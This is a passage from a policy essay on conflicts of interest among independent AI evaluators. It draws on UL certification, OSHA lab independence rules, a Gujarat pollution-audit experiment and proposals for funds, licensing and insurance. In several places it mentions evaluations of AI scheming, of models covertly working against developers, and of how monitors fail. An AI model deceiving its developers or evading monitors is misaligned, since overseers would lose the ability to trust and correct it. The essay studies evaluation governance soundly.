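Follow-up work also gives a laboratory a financial reason to pass products. UL Solutions' *Annual Report 2025* attributes about 28% of revenue to certification testing and about 33% to ongoing certification, which includes factory inspections after a product has passed. If a product never passes, its manufacturer pays for the test but not for the inspections. An AI evaluator that sold yearly monitoring of certified models would have the same incentive, even if it sold no fixes.

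### Rival laboratories and the American independence rule

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to use certified versions of many products. *Safety Testing or Certification of Certain Workplace Equipment and Materials* (1988) removed the names of particular laboratories from OSHA's rules and set criteria that any laboratory could try to meet. It allowed two established laboratories, UL and FMRC, to keep their existing procedures for five years. Laboratories that qualify are called Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories. There were 19 by January 2020, according to *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020), published by Intertek, a rival of UL.

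More laboratories give manufacturers more choice, including the choice of a lenient one. OSHA reduces this danger by requiring recognised test standards, auditing the laboratories, and granting recognition for only five years at a time. The current rule, 29 CFR 1910.7 (eCFR, *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*), also requires factory and field inspections, and requires a laboratory to be "completely independent" of the manufacturers and vendors of the products it tests and of the employers who must use them.

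Under OSHA's rules, a "completely independent" testing organisation can still use a manufacturer's own test data. In *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Clarification of the Types of Programs and Procedures* (1995), the agency explained that an organisation financially independent of manufacturers, vendors and users must do the analysis and make the decision. Before using a manufacturer's data, it must watch the manufacturer's tests and repeat them in its own laboratory. It must then make yearly site visits and retest random samples.

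OSHA made an exception for equipment used in hazardous locations, such as places where sparks could cause an explosion. A laboratory may not rely on the manufacturer's data for these products, partly because many of the tests involve subjective analysis. The same reasoning suggests that an AI evaluator could accept a developer's logs of how many attacks succeeded, after checking a sample, but should judge for itself how serious the attacks were.

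OSHA has also banned a laboratory from doing both jobs for the same client. When it recognised National Technical Systems in 1998, it barred the laboratory from testing or certifying products for any client to which the laboratory sold design or similar services. OSHA (2014) explained that it imposed the condition as a precaution and had no evidence that the laboratory was selling such services to manufacturers. The condition fits the refund case well. The testing firm could keep its filter business, but the company with the refund agent would have to choose between buying the filter and buying the evaluation from that firm.

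### When one owner controls both sides

OSHA's longest dispute over separate companies involved Curtis-Straus, a laboratory in Massachusetts. Bureau Veritas, a testing group, bought the laboratory in 2005. Bureau Veritas's main owner was Wendel, an investment company that also owned part of Legrand, which makes electrical products. Several layers of companies separated the laboratory from Legrand, but Wendel could profit from both.

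Under its policy at the time, OSHA presumed that a laboratory was under improper pressure if a manufacturer, or a manufacturer's major owner, held more than 2% of it. The laboratory had to prove otherwise with "clear and convincing evidence". According to OSHA's *Curtis-Straus LLC* (2014), Wendel indirectly owned about 58% of Curtis-Straus when the agency issued its preliminary finding.

Curtis-Straus argued that it had "firewalls", including a compliance committee, outside auditors and changes to its board, and that Wendel did not manage its daily operations. OSHA replied that a parent company can change a subsidiary's policies and leaders, or sell the subsidiary, without running it day to day. Wendel sold its last shares in Legrand in 2013, but this did not resolve the conflict of interest, because Wendel owned other manufacturers and could buy more.

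OSHA renewed the laboratory's recognition in April 2014, subject to several conditions:

- An outside monitor, paid by Curtis-Straus but approved by OSHA, must check whether Wendel or its subsidiaries make, sell or use any product the laboratory tests, or any component in it.
- If a product fails, the monitor must find out whether a Wendel company sells a competing product.
- The laboratory and its immediate parent may not share directors with Wendel, Bureau Veritas's main company or any other Wendel subsidiary.
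- The laboratory must keep its existing firewalls.

The condition on failed products is especially relevant to AI because it addresses the risk that a laboratory will be too harsh. A monitor at an AI evaluator could likewise check, for every severe finding, whether the evaluator or a sister company sells a fix. The monitor could start by comparing how often the evaluator rates doubtful faults as severe when it sells a fix and when it does not. It would not need to decide whether each rating was right.

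OSHA agreed to this arrangement partly because someone could check it. In 2008, it had refused to renew its recognition of Electro-Test, a laboratory owned by the manufacturer Emerson Electric. Electro-Test had promised not to knowingly test products from Emerson-owned companies, but the promise did not seem to cover components, and Emerson bought and sold companies too often for OSHA to keep track. By contrast, OSHA let Intertek keep its recognition after Intertek's parent bought a small manufacturer, because that manufacturer made only one type of product, which Intertek could refuse to test.

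An AI developer can fairly easily check whether a small evaluator's one monitoring product affects a finding. The developer would find this much harder to check for a consulting firm with hundreds of clients and dozens of AI products, even if that firm had more elaborate internal barriers.

The Curtis-Straus case also shows how long a dispute over independence can last. The laboratory applied for renewal in June 2004, OSHA told it in April 2007 that it did not appear to meet the independence policy, and the final decision came seven years later. Under OSHA's rules, a laboratory that applies on time keeps its recognition until the agency decides. An AI contract should specify what happens during such a dispute. For example, it could bar the firm from issuing new certificates until an outsider has reviewed the conflict.

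OSHA has since replaced the directive that contained the 2% test with *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines*. A developer could still adopt a low ownership threshold that shifts the burden of proof to the evaluator. Under a 2% rule, Goodfire would have to disclose the size of Anthropic's stake before assessing OpenAI and, if the stake exceeded 2%, show why its findings were still reliable.

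### From nonprofit to listed company

UL moved its testing and certification business into a for-profit company in 2012 and reorganised into three bodies in 2022. The for-profit body completed its initial public offering in April 2024 (UL Solutions, 2025).

- UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit, does safety research.
- UL Standards & Engagement, also a nonprofit, develops standards. UL Research Institutes is its sole member.
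- UL Solutions, the listed company, tests and certifies products. UL Standards & Engagement controls most of its shareholder votes.

Nonprofit control may protect UL Solutions from investors who want quick profits at the expense of its reputation. But it also means that the body that writes standards owns shares in a company that sells testing, and those shares may rise in value if a new standard creates more testing work. This conflict is weaker than that of a firm that sells a filter and then retests it, because standards go through a more open process than private test reports do.

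The three-way split also does little about the combined-services conflict, because UL Solutions sells both certification and advice. Its Software and Advisory segment had revenue of $393 million in 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, or about 13% of the company's $3.05 billion total. The segment's products help customers manage regulations, trace their supply chains and meet sustainability goals. That share excludes some advice, because the Consumer segment, which certifies products such as appliances and medical devices, also sold advice and training on critical systems.

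UL Solutions plans to increase its "share of wallet" by speeding up cross-selling, according to its annual report, which says that about 65% of its global and strategic accounts bought software or advisory services in 2025 to complement its testing and certification. It is therefore common for the same customer to have both kinds of relationship with the company. But the 65% may include customers who bought software or advice unrelated to the products UL certified. A retailer, for example, might buy software for tracking chemicals and have its lamps certified separately.

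In a list of business risks reproduced by CapEdge, UL Solutions warns that a real or perceived conflict between its testing and its advisory services could damage its accreditations or reputation. The company says in its annual report that accreditors and regulators require it to be impartial, and that it has a global governance structure to help it comply.

The clearest separation is a ban that applies to medical devices. UL Solutions says on its website that it cannot provide consultancy to customers for whom it does certain European, British and international certification work on these devices. Elsewhere, how strict the separation is depends on each certification scheme's rules. For example, when UL certifies products under ISO/IEC 17065, that standard's restrictions on consultancy apply.

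OSHA seems to have worried less about UL's advisory business. During its own dispute, Curtis-Straus asked what concerns the agency had raised when UL bought Springboard Engineering, which advised companies on making products more reliable. OSHA answered that it had imposed no independence conditions on UL and that Curtis-Straus had not explained why the comparison was relevant. Owning an advisory firm is different from owning a manufacturer, but an adviser can also end up judging its own work, as OSHA recognised when it restricted National Technical Systems.

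### UL's AI certificates

UL Solutions has brought the same mix of services to AI. On 31 October 2025, it published UL 3115, a set of requirements for products that use AI, and it began selling certification against them three days later. The areas covered include robustness, reliability, transparency, privacy, fairness and security (UL Solutions, 2025). A product that passes can carry the UL Mark.

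In the same announcement, the company offers advice on using AI responsibly in product development, as well as a service that verifies marketing claims about AI. A manufacturer could buy advice while designing a product and later ask UL Solutions to certify it. The announcement gives no rule for this situation like the one for medical devices. A buyer of the certified product should ask whether UL Solutions also advised on its design.

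UL 3115 also differs from the standards that UL built its reputation on. It is an "outline of investigation", which UL Solutions develops itself when no established UL standard exists. The same company wrote the requirements, decides which products pass and sells advice in the field. This arrangement may be the only practical way to start in a new field, but it makes outside review of the requirements more important.

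UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates in March, for an energy management system made by Qcells and a smart-building platform made by Omniconn. Both are finished products with fairly narrow uses, so the certificates provide little evidence about whether the same method would work for a general-purpose frontier model.

### What UL's record shows about private testing

UL is an obvious example for anyone arguing that private testing can make a dangerous technology safer. It started without a government mandate, developed tests that manufacturers accepted, and kept checking products after they passed. UL Research Institutes reports that more than six million fire extinguishers carried the UL mark by 1923 and that UL marks now appear on more than 22 billion products a year.

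Those numbers are good evidence of demand, but much weaker evidence of safety. One fair without a major electrical fire could have been luck, and the number of labels, even in the billions, does not measure how many injuries the tests prevented. A better study would compare accident rates for certified and uncertified versions of the same product. Even then, careful manufacturers might be more likely to seek certification, which would make the tests look more effective than they are.

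A certified product can still be dangerous if the standard omits a hazard nobody expected, or if the factory switches to a cheaper part between inspections. Certification reduces the risk of a switched part only if inspectors visit often enough and check the right parts. For AI, unexpected hazards are probably the more serious risk, because researchers are still discovering new ways for models to fail.

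UL's history is evidence that private testing can work with strong outside checks. At the start, insurers had their own money at risk. OSHA later created legal demand for certified products, opened the market to rivals and audited the laboratories. Testing against a published standard also lets a second laboratory repeat the work. It is hard to say how well UL would have performed without these checks, and AI evaluators currently face few of them.

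UL's long survival does not show that combining certification and advice is harmless. UL built its reputation under a very different structure and funding, and customers may keep trusting a familiar mark for years after the incentives behind it change. The Indian credit-rating agencies also had separate consulting subsidiaries, yet they gave higher ratings to companies that bought consulting from those subsidiaries.

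A ban on combining the services can also become less practical as laboratories merge. UL Solutions made 56 acquisitions between 2010 and 2025 and, according to its announcement on Business Wire, agreed in April 2026 to buy the electrical and electronics testing business of Eurofins, a rival, for about €575 million. Each such merger can leave a manufacturer with one fewer testing laboratory that has not advised it.

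### Splitting an accounting firm

The largest accounting firms have also faced pressure to separate auditing from consulting. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, chose operational separation, which keeps the audit practice apart from the rest of the business without breaking up the firm. EY, one of the four largest firms, planned to go further and split into separate businesses, but abandoned the plan.

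Operational separation is a kind of internal barrier. It can give audit its own managers and make it harder for consultants to influence an auditor's pay or promotion. But the two practices still share a name, and the firm still benefits when either one wins work. The shared name also gives consultants a reason to want sound audits, because they suffer too when an audit scandal damages the brand.

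A complete break-up would remove the shared profits, provided the same people did not keep large stakes in both companies. It also costs more, because the owners must divide the clients, debts and technology, and decide what to do with specialists whom both companies need. There is more to divide the longer the two businesses operate together. People who expect to be worse off after the break-up have a reason to resist it.

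This is a good reason for AI evaluators to settle the question early. A firm with 40 staff and one monitoring product could move the product into an independent company in a few months. If it waits until half its revenue comes from the product and its testers depend on the product team's software, separation may cost too much for anyone to insist on it.

### The safeguards proposed for frontier AI

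The most detailed proposal for AI auditors is by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Published in January, it sets out how private auditors could verify developers' safety and security claims. Its contributors include staff from Apollo Research and UL Solutions, both of which sell other services alongside evaluation, although the paper notes that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. The main safeguards for independence are:

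- Audit firms should keep "strict boundaries" between assurance and other work such as consulting, and there should be restrictions on the non-audit services they sell.
- Payment should not depend on the result.
- Firms should avoid depending on any single client for a large share of their revenue.
- Lead auditors should hold no direct shares in the developer, and everyone else on the audit should disclose any they hold.
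- People who move between auditors and developers, in either direction, should observe a cooling-off period.
- Auditors should disclose financial and advisory ties, for example in a public register.
- Standard contract terms should make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor.

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues falls somewhere between internal barriers and a ban on doing both jobs for the same client. It does not require auditors to do only audits. Brundage and colleagues expect accounting firms, law firms and security-testing companies to take part, and most of these sell other services. But they do not say which non-audit services should be off limits, or whether a strict boundary can exist within a single firm. Two evaluators could both accept the proposal even if one refused to sell fixes to any audit client and the other only moved its sales staff to a different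 floor.

Limiting the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from any one client can also conflict with restricting its other work. Brundage and colleagues doubt that specialised AI auditors could stay below the 10% or 15% limits common in finance, and they note that taking on other kinds of work would make this easier. If an auditor earned all its revenue equally from six developers, then doubled that revenue by selling a monitoring tool to hospitals and banks, each developer's share would fall from 16.7% to 8.3%.

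Selling fixes would make an auditor less afraid of losing any one developer, but it would also give the auditor a product to promote. Testing AI systems for businesses outside the frontier industry, without selling them fixes, would diversify its income with less risk. A limit on the share of revenue an auditor can earn from one developer should therefore leave remediation income out of the calculation. Otherwise, the auditor could meet the limit by selling fixes, which would create the conflict the other safeguards are meant to prevent.

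Brundage and colleagues would allow some exceptions for individuals because there are few qualified experts. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many of them, a recent employee of a developer could work on a narrow technical part of the audit without leading it. Any such exception should be explained and prominently disclosed. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which would make it harder for someone without a conflict to act as a front for a subcontractor who does the real work.

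### Would Apollo's product team be separate enough?

Apollo Research, which sells the monitoring tool Watcher, would meet several of these safeguards. Its own conflict rules cover pay and shareholdings, and the protocol for its work inside OpenAI adds cooling-off periods and disclosure.

The boundary between evaluation and product work is less convincing, because the product team and the monitoring researchers inform each other's work. If those researchers also test a developer's monitor, they can learn how it fails while helping to improve a competing product. Going by Apollo's published description, that arrangement would probably not count as a strict boundary.

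Apollo's scheming evaluations have a better claim to independence, because a different team does them. But Watcher detects deception, so a report that a model deceives its users could help sell the tool. If the researchers who run these evaluations own shares in Apollo, they would gain from those sales even if they never spoke to the product team. A separate team lowers s, but shared ownership keeps it above zero.

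Apollo could meet a stricter reading of the proposal without giving up Watcher. It could refuse to sell the tool to a developer during an evaluation and for a year afterwards, leave evaluations of competing monitors to other firms, and base evaluators' bonuses on the quality of their tests instead of company profits. An outside party could check that Apollo keeps these promises, as at Curtis-Straus. Apollo would probably lose the most by no longer evaluating competing monitors, because it is good at breaking them partly from having built its own.

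## Choosing who appoints and pays the evaluator

An evaluator that sells no fixes still needs developers to hire it again. In the formula for a doubtful finding, qR − dF, a ban on selling fixes sets R to zero but leaves dF. This term is the testing work the evaluator can expect to lose by reporting the fault. Removing it requires someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator and control its pay. The best evidence that this can work comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

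### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 a court in the state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state pollution regulator. The written rules seemed strict, since a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for an inaccurate report.

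*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Taking all the required measurements at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

Working with the regulator, the researchers studied all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. In 2009 they randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years and made four changes:

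1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

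Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 7% of these plants as above the legal limit, but 59% were above it in the repeat readings. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants as just within the limit (75% to 100% of it), but only 19% were in that range when the readings were repeated. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

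The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. The same firms reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants that had hired them directly, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting better auditors. Some false reporting remained, as auditors in the new system still put 39% of particulate readings just within the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

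Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollution. But most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant.

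The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's utilities made up over 70% of the regulator's actions when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but under 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty. The White House accord has no stated penalties, so better evaluators alone might have less effect on AI developers.

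### What the experiment can't separate

Every plant in the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, a higher fixed audit fee paid from a central pool, and repeat measurements at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the three changes depended on one another. If nobody repeats the measurements, a plant can secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with repeat measurements. If the fixed fee is too low, auditors have a reason to skip the work.

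The effect of the bonuses is slightly easier to isolate because they started a year later. When they began, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not assign them at random, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed.

An AI developer that copied only the random assignment could not count on an 80% reduction in false reports. The auditors also recommended pollution controls in their reports, but the researchers did not compare auditors who could sell those controls with auditors who couldn't. The results are therefore evidence about dF, the fear of losing the client, but not about qR, the hope of a sale.

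Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same instruments, but two competent testers may disagree about how serious an AI fault is. Repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses would therefore work better for counts, such as 38 successful attacks in 200 attempts, than for severity ratings.

Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Suppose only three organisations can test a frontier model for scheming, and each has a 40% chance of being ineligible because it has sold the developer a fix. There is then a 35% chance that at most one is eligible, leaving no choice to randomise. Banning evaluators from selling fixes would remove a conflict and make random assignment more practical. Duflo and colleagues add that assignments of more than a year may be better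 where auditors need time to learn about a client.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed fee.

Rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) address both conflicts. They call for random assignment and bar auditors from reviewing their own firm's earlier work or a project from which they can reasonably expect to gain financially. Income from selling a repair could arguably count as such a gain. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines and also list audits assigned by the company itself among an auditor's jobs. Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that companies can still hire auditors and that the rules do not mention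 conflicts arising from how auditors are paid.

### Six ways to appoint and pay an AI evaluator

| Who is in charge | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Does this stop the evaluator selling fixes? | Could the party in charge profit from fixes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Developer | Only if the contract bans it | Not usually, since it buys them |
| Philanthropy | Evaluator and developer, by agreement | Donors | Only if the grant bans it | Yes, if donors own shares in a company that sells them |
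| Pooled fund | Fund administrator | Developers, through compulsory fees | Yes, for the companies it evaluates, in the main proposal | Only if the fund starts selling tools or advice |
| Public body | Agency, or its own staff do the work | Taxpayers or developers | Only if the agency's rules ban it | Not usually |
| State licensing | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Only if the licence bans it | Not usually, since the developer still appoints |
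| Insurer | Insurer | Developer, through premiums | Not automatically | Yes, if it sells safety products or services |

The White House accord lets developers choose their evaluators. This is the fastest option, because it needs no new law or institution and a developer can pick the evaluator that best understands its systems. Reputation gives evaluators some reason to be honest. Duflo and colleagues cite evidence that more accurate auditors charged higher prices even in Gujarat's old system, but auditors in that system still falsely reported 29% of readings.

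Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues object in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) that developers can choose a lenient evaluator. They argue that the accord's voluntary approach could degrade independent evaluation. A developer that finds it convenient to get evaluations and fixes from one firm also has little reason to forbid its evaluator to sell fixes.

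A developer can still give up some of its control voluntarily. Meta did so when it set up its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against its decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to run the board for six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, and its trustees must consent before a contract ends early. But Kalkar and colleagues note that the board depends on Meta to keep adding money to the trust.

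An AI developer could use a similar arrangement before any law requires it. Its independent board committee could choose an evaluator for three years and deposit the full fee with a trustee, and a second firm could repeat a random sample of the tests. The evaluator would then have much less to lose from an unfavourable report, at least until the third year, when it might think about renewal. A rule against reappointment would solve that problem, but it would exclude one of the few qualified evaluators.

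Philanthropic donations let an evaluator such as METR operate without fees from AI developers, though it still needs access to their models. Donors may also own shares in AI companies, and donations may not keep up with demand for evaluations. Nonprofits can also sell fixes, so donors concerned about this conflict should fund evaluators only on the condition that they don't.

### A compulsory fund

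Kalkar and colleagues want legislation that makes developers pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. One body would decide which evaluators qualify. A separately governed administrator would collect fees from developers on a sliding scale and use them to pay for evaluations, as follows:

1. Evaluators bid by submitting a plan that sets out the system version, the methods and the evidence they need.
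2. A committee first checks each bidder's competence, security and conflicts of interest, then compares the costs of the acceptable plans. Developers and bidders have no vote.
3. The developer may object that the chosen evaluator has a conflict or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
4. The fund pays when the evaluator reaches agreed milestones, such as delivering its evidence. It pays no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults.
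5. A protected reserve pays for retests and repeat evaluations, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator can veto.

This is close to the Gujarat system, although the committee would choose on merit or by rotation instead of at random. It would greatly reduce dF, since a developer could no longer punish an evaluator by hiring someone else. The administrator would have that power instead, so an evaluator might worry about pleasing the administrator, especially if the committee had strong views about which risks matter.

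Kalkar and colleagues also say that evaluators should not sell fixes or advice to the companies they evaluate. This ban would still let an evaluator sell fixes to the developer's customers, so the fund should also refuse to assign evaluators to products that compete with ones they sell.

The fund would have no fixes to sell at first, but it would pay for training and new testing methods as well as evaluations. If it later sold a monitoring tool to cover its costs, it would benefit whenever evaluators found faults that the tool could catch. Kalkar and colleagues propose sharing the results of its work on testing methods with everyone on equal terms, which would reduce that risk. Two of the paper's authors run an initiative that develops evaluation methods, so they could benefit from the fund's spending on such methods.

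The American examples in the paper support compulsory fees better than they support assigned evaluators. Public companies must pay fees to the PCAOB, but those fees fund the supervision of auditors, and each company still hires its own auditor. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the government's review of their clinical trials, but they run those trials themselves. Gujarat is a better precedent for taking the choice of evaluator away from the party being evaluated.

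The main practical objection to the fund is that it needs a law and several institutions that do not yet exist. A voluntary version could start sooner. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers, but independent committees evaluate its projects. AI developers could jointly fund evaluations in the same way, though any of them could stop paying.

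### A public agency

A government agency could appoint a private evaluator for each developer, much as the failed 2010 proposal for credit ratings would have assigned a rating agency to each new bond. Alternatively, it could intervene only when it had doubts. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to pay for an independent review, with either the regulator or the firm appointing the reviewer. With a similar power over AI, an agency could leave routine evaluations to developers and appoint its own evaluator after a suspicious report or a serious incident.

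Some proposals would have public staff run the tests. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology in September 2026, lists among recent ideas a single independent or semi-independent testing organisation and a government body that approves AI systems before release. Public testers would not need a developer's repeat business, and they would normally have no fixes to sell. An agency that used contractors would still need to ban them from selling fixes.

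The usual objection to government oversight of evaluators is that governments can't hire enough experts. In India, for example, the government told parliament in March 2025 that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution control boards were vacant, according to Mongabay India. Kalkar and colleagues warn that political changes, funding restrictions and salary caps could also weaken a government body that oversees AI evaluators.

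Public ownership does not guarantee independence either. Mongabay India reports that permits are the largest source of income for several of the Indian boards, which gives them a reason to keep issuing permits. An AI agency funded by approval fees could face similar pressure, so its budget should not depend on how many models it approves.

### Licensed verifiers

The most popular proposal among American legislators is to license independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The nonprofit Fathom, which wrote model legislation for the idea, explains it in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government sets safety outcomes and licenses several expert organisations, which compete to check whether AI systems achieve those outcomes. Developers volunteer for verification to gain public trust and more certainty about their legal position.

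Supporters argue that private experts understand AI better than legislators do and can update their tests faster. Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball has argued for a version he calls "private governance". Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that sets up a pilot with up to five IVOs, and Virginia has ordered a study. Sources disagree about whether California's bill, SB 813, became law. Kalkar and colleagues list it as enacted in September 2026 as a voluntary scheme for designating IVOs, but an essay supporting compulsory insurance says it failed.

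AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, also on the Institute for Law & AI's website, objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own IVO. Competition would then reward the verifiers that developers like best, who may not be the most careful. The studies of bond ratings and vehicle inspections give this concern some support.

Attaching legal benefits to certification can increase the pressure on evaluators to be lenient. In Connecticut, certification can help a company defend itself in court, and the version of SB 813 described in the essay would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits. The more a certificate is worth to a developer, the more the developer gains by finding an IVO that will grant it.

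Supporters can reply that only the state can revoke a licence, so developers can't use that power to punish a strict evaluator. A bill in Ohio, for example, would let the state do this if an IVO's independence was compromised or its methods became obsolete. The threat deters lenient evaluations only if the state can detect them, as repeat measurements did in Gujarat. A better reply is that licensing doesn't require developers to choose their own evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues would license IVOs and have the fund assign them, which would answer most of the essay's objection without requiring insurance.

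Licensing proposals often cover the sale of fixes in less detail. Fathom's summary separates the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard, but it doesn't mention who supplies repairs. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that many AI assurance providers both test systems and offer platforms for companies to run their own tests, so a strict ban on selling any related product could disqualify much of the industry. A licence should at least ban an independent verification organisation (IVO) from verifying a system that uses the IVO's own filter or monitor, and specify whether testing platforms count as fixes.

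The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. It points to New York City's audits of hiring tools, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Even a completely independent verification organization (IVO) could miss the most important risk if the law didn't require it to assess that risk.

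According to Kalkar and colleagues, the Center also found that many evaluators share social circles and similar views of AI risk with developers' staff. Changing who pays the evaluators would not remove these ties. An appointing body could partly compensate by choosing evaluators from different fields, but this is harder while so few people can do the work.

### Compulsory insurance

The AI Frontiers essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that must pay when a model causes harm loses money if its safety assessment is too optimistic. It therefore has reason to appoint a careful evaluator, charge riskier developers more, and refuse to cover the most dangerous ones. Insurers paid for UL's first tests for much the same reason.

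Insurers may also gain more from safety than any single customer. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects its neighbours. The homeowner gets only part of the benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gets much more of it. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers might pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

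Insurance can also create moral hazard, making people less careful because someone else will pay for their mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) weighs this effect against the ways insurers reduce harm, such as inspections, safety conditions and higher premiums for risky customers. Some insurers have reduced harm well, but critics have found others that set premiums too low to win market share, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper or hide information to avoid liability. An insurer competing for OpenAI's business could therefore have the same reason as OpenAI to appoint a lenient evaluator.

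Trout concludes that a broad insurance requirement would work poorly for frontier AI. He prefers a narrow requirement for catastrophic risks, ideally with a single specialised insurer covering the few largest developers, so that they could not shop around for a more lenient insurer. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that also writes AI standards, though he says it did not fund the research.

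The biggest problem is that insurance gives the weakest incentive to pay for testing where the possible damage is largest. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $50 billion, the policy pays at most $1 billion, and better testing would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The testing would prevent an average of $250 million in damage a year but save the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to spend more than that on it. Raising the limit helps only up to the amount the insurer can afford to pay, and no insurer could compensate people for a disaster that destroyed the economy.

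Private insurers are already wary of much smaller AI losses. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports that standard forms excluding AI risks took effect in January 2026 and policies written specifically for AI remain rare. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers lack the data on past losses they need to set prices. It recommends a public database of AI incidents and a federal backstop for losses too large for the private market, modelled on the American scheme for nuclear accidents. A backstop could persuade insurers to offer cover, but it would also weaken their reason to test carefully, because taxpayers would bear the worst losses.

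CSIS also wants governments to license IVOs. Licensing could work alongside insurance, since an insurer needs someone to test the model and could hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would then work for the insurer, which loses money if the report is too lenient, rather than for the developer, which wants the model to pass.

Developers could also insure one another by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as many large American law firms have done (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Each developer would have a financial reason to watch the others, since it would help pay for their disasters. But the companies under evaluation would again control who evaluates them. They might agree to go easy on one another, or use a harsh evaluation to slow down a rival. A mutual would therefore need outside directors to choose its evaluators.

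Another option is for investors to bear the loss. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds and pay investors regular interest. The investors' money would be held in a separate fund, which would pay out if a defined disaster occurred. The payout would not depend on an insurer staying solvent, but it couldn't exceed the size of the bond. The interest rate would depend on an index of each developer's safety, which the article suggests METR and Apollo, among others, could help to build. If Apollo's ratings affected a developer's interest costs, the developer might buy Apollo's product Watcher in the hope of a better rating. Anyone who helps to rate developers for the index should therefore be barred from selling them fixes.

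An insurer can have a similar conflict. Trout notes that companies sometimes buy insurance partly for the loss-prevention services that come with it. An insurer that sold an email filter and offered lower premiums to customers who installed it could profit from an evaluator's alarming report, even if it had chosen the evaluator for its accuracy.

An insurer that also sells filters would have more reason to be honest than an ordinary seller, because it bears the loss if a filter fails, but perhaps not enough. In the refund case, reporting that the filter fails its retest costs the seller an average of $300,000 in refunds to the client. Suppose that hiding the failure has a 10% chance of leading to an insurance claim. Reporting it would then save the insurer money only if the claim would exceed $3 million. The largest refund in the tests was $4,200, so a thief would need more than 700 refunds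 of that size to cause such a loss. An insurer that appoints evaluators should therefore sell no fixes, take no commission on other firms' products, and give the same discount for any fix that works equally well.

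## Writing the terms for reporting, repair and retesting

An evaluator's contract has to settle who is told about a fault, who repairs it and who checks the repair, no matter who appoints the evaluator. Under the White House accord, each developer negotiates these terms for itself. OpenAI has already done so for the embedded assessments it announced in November 2026. Two of the four evaluators, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published many of the conditions they accepted.

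| | What it examines | Extent | Pay | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Normally charges a market rate | Two public reports |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | Embedded researchers using Goodfire's own platform | OpenAI's general policy is to offer assessors pay | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
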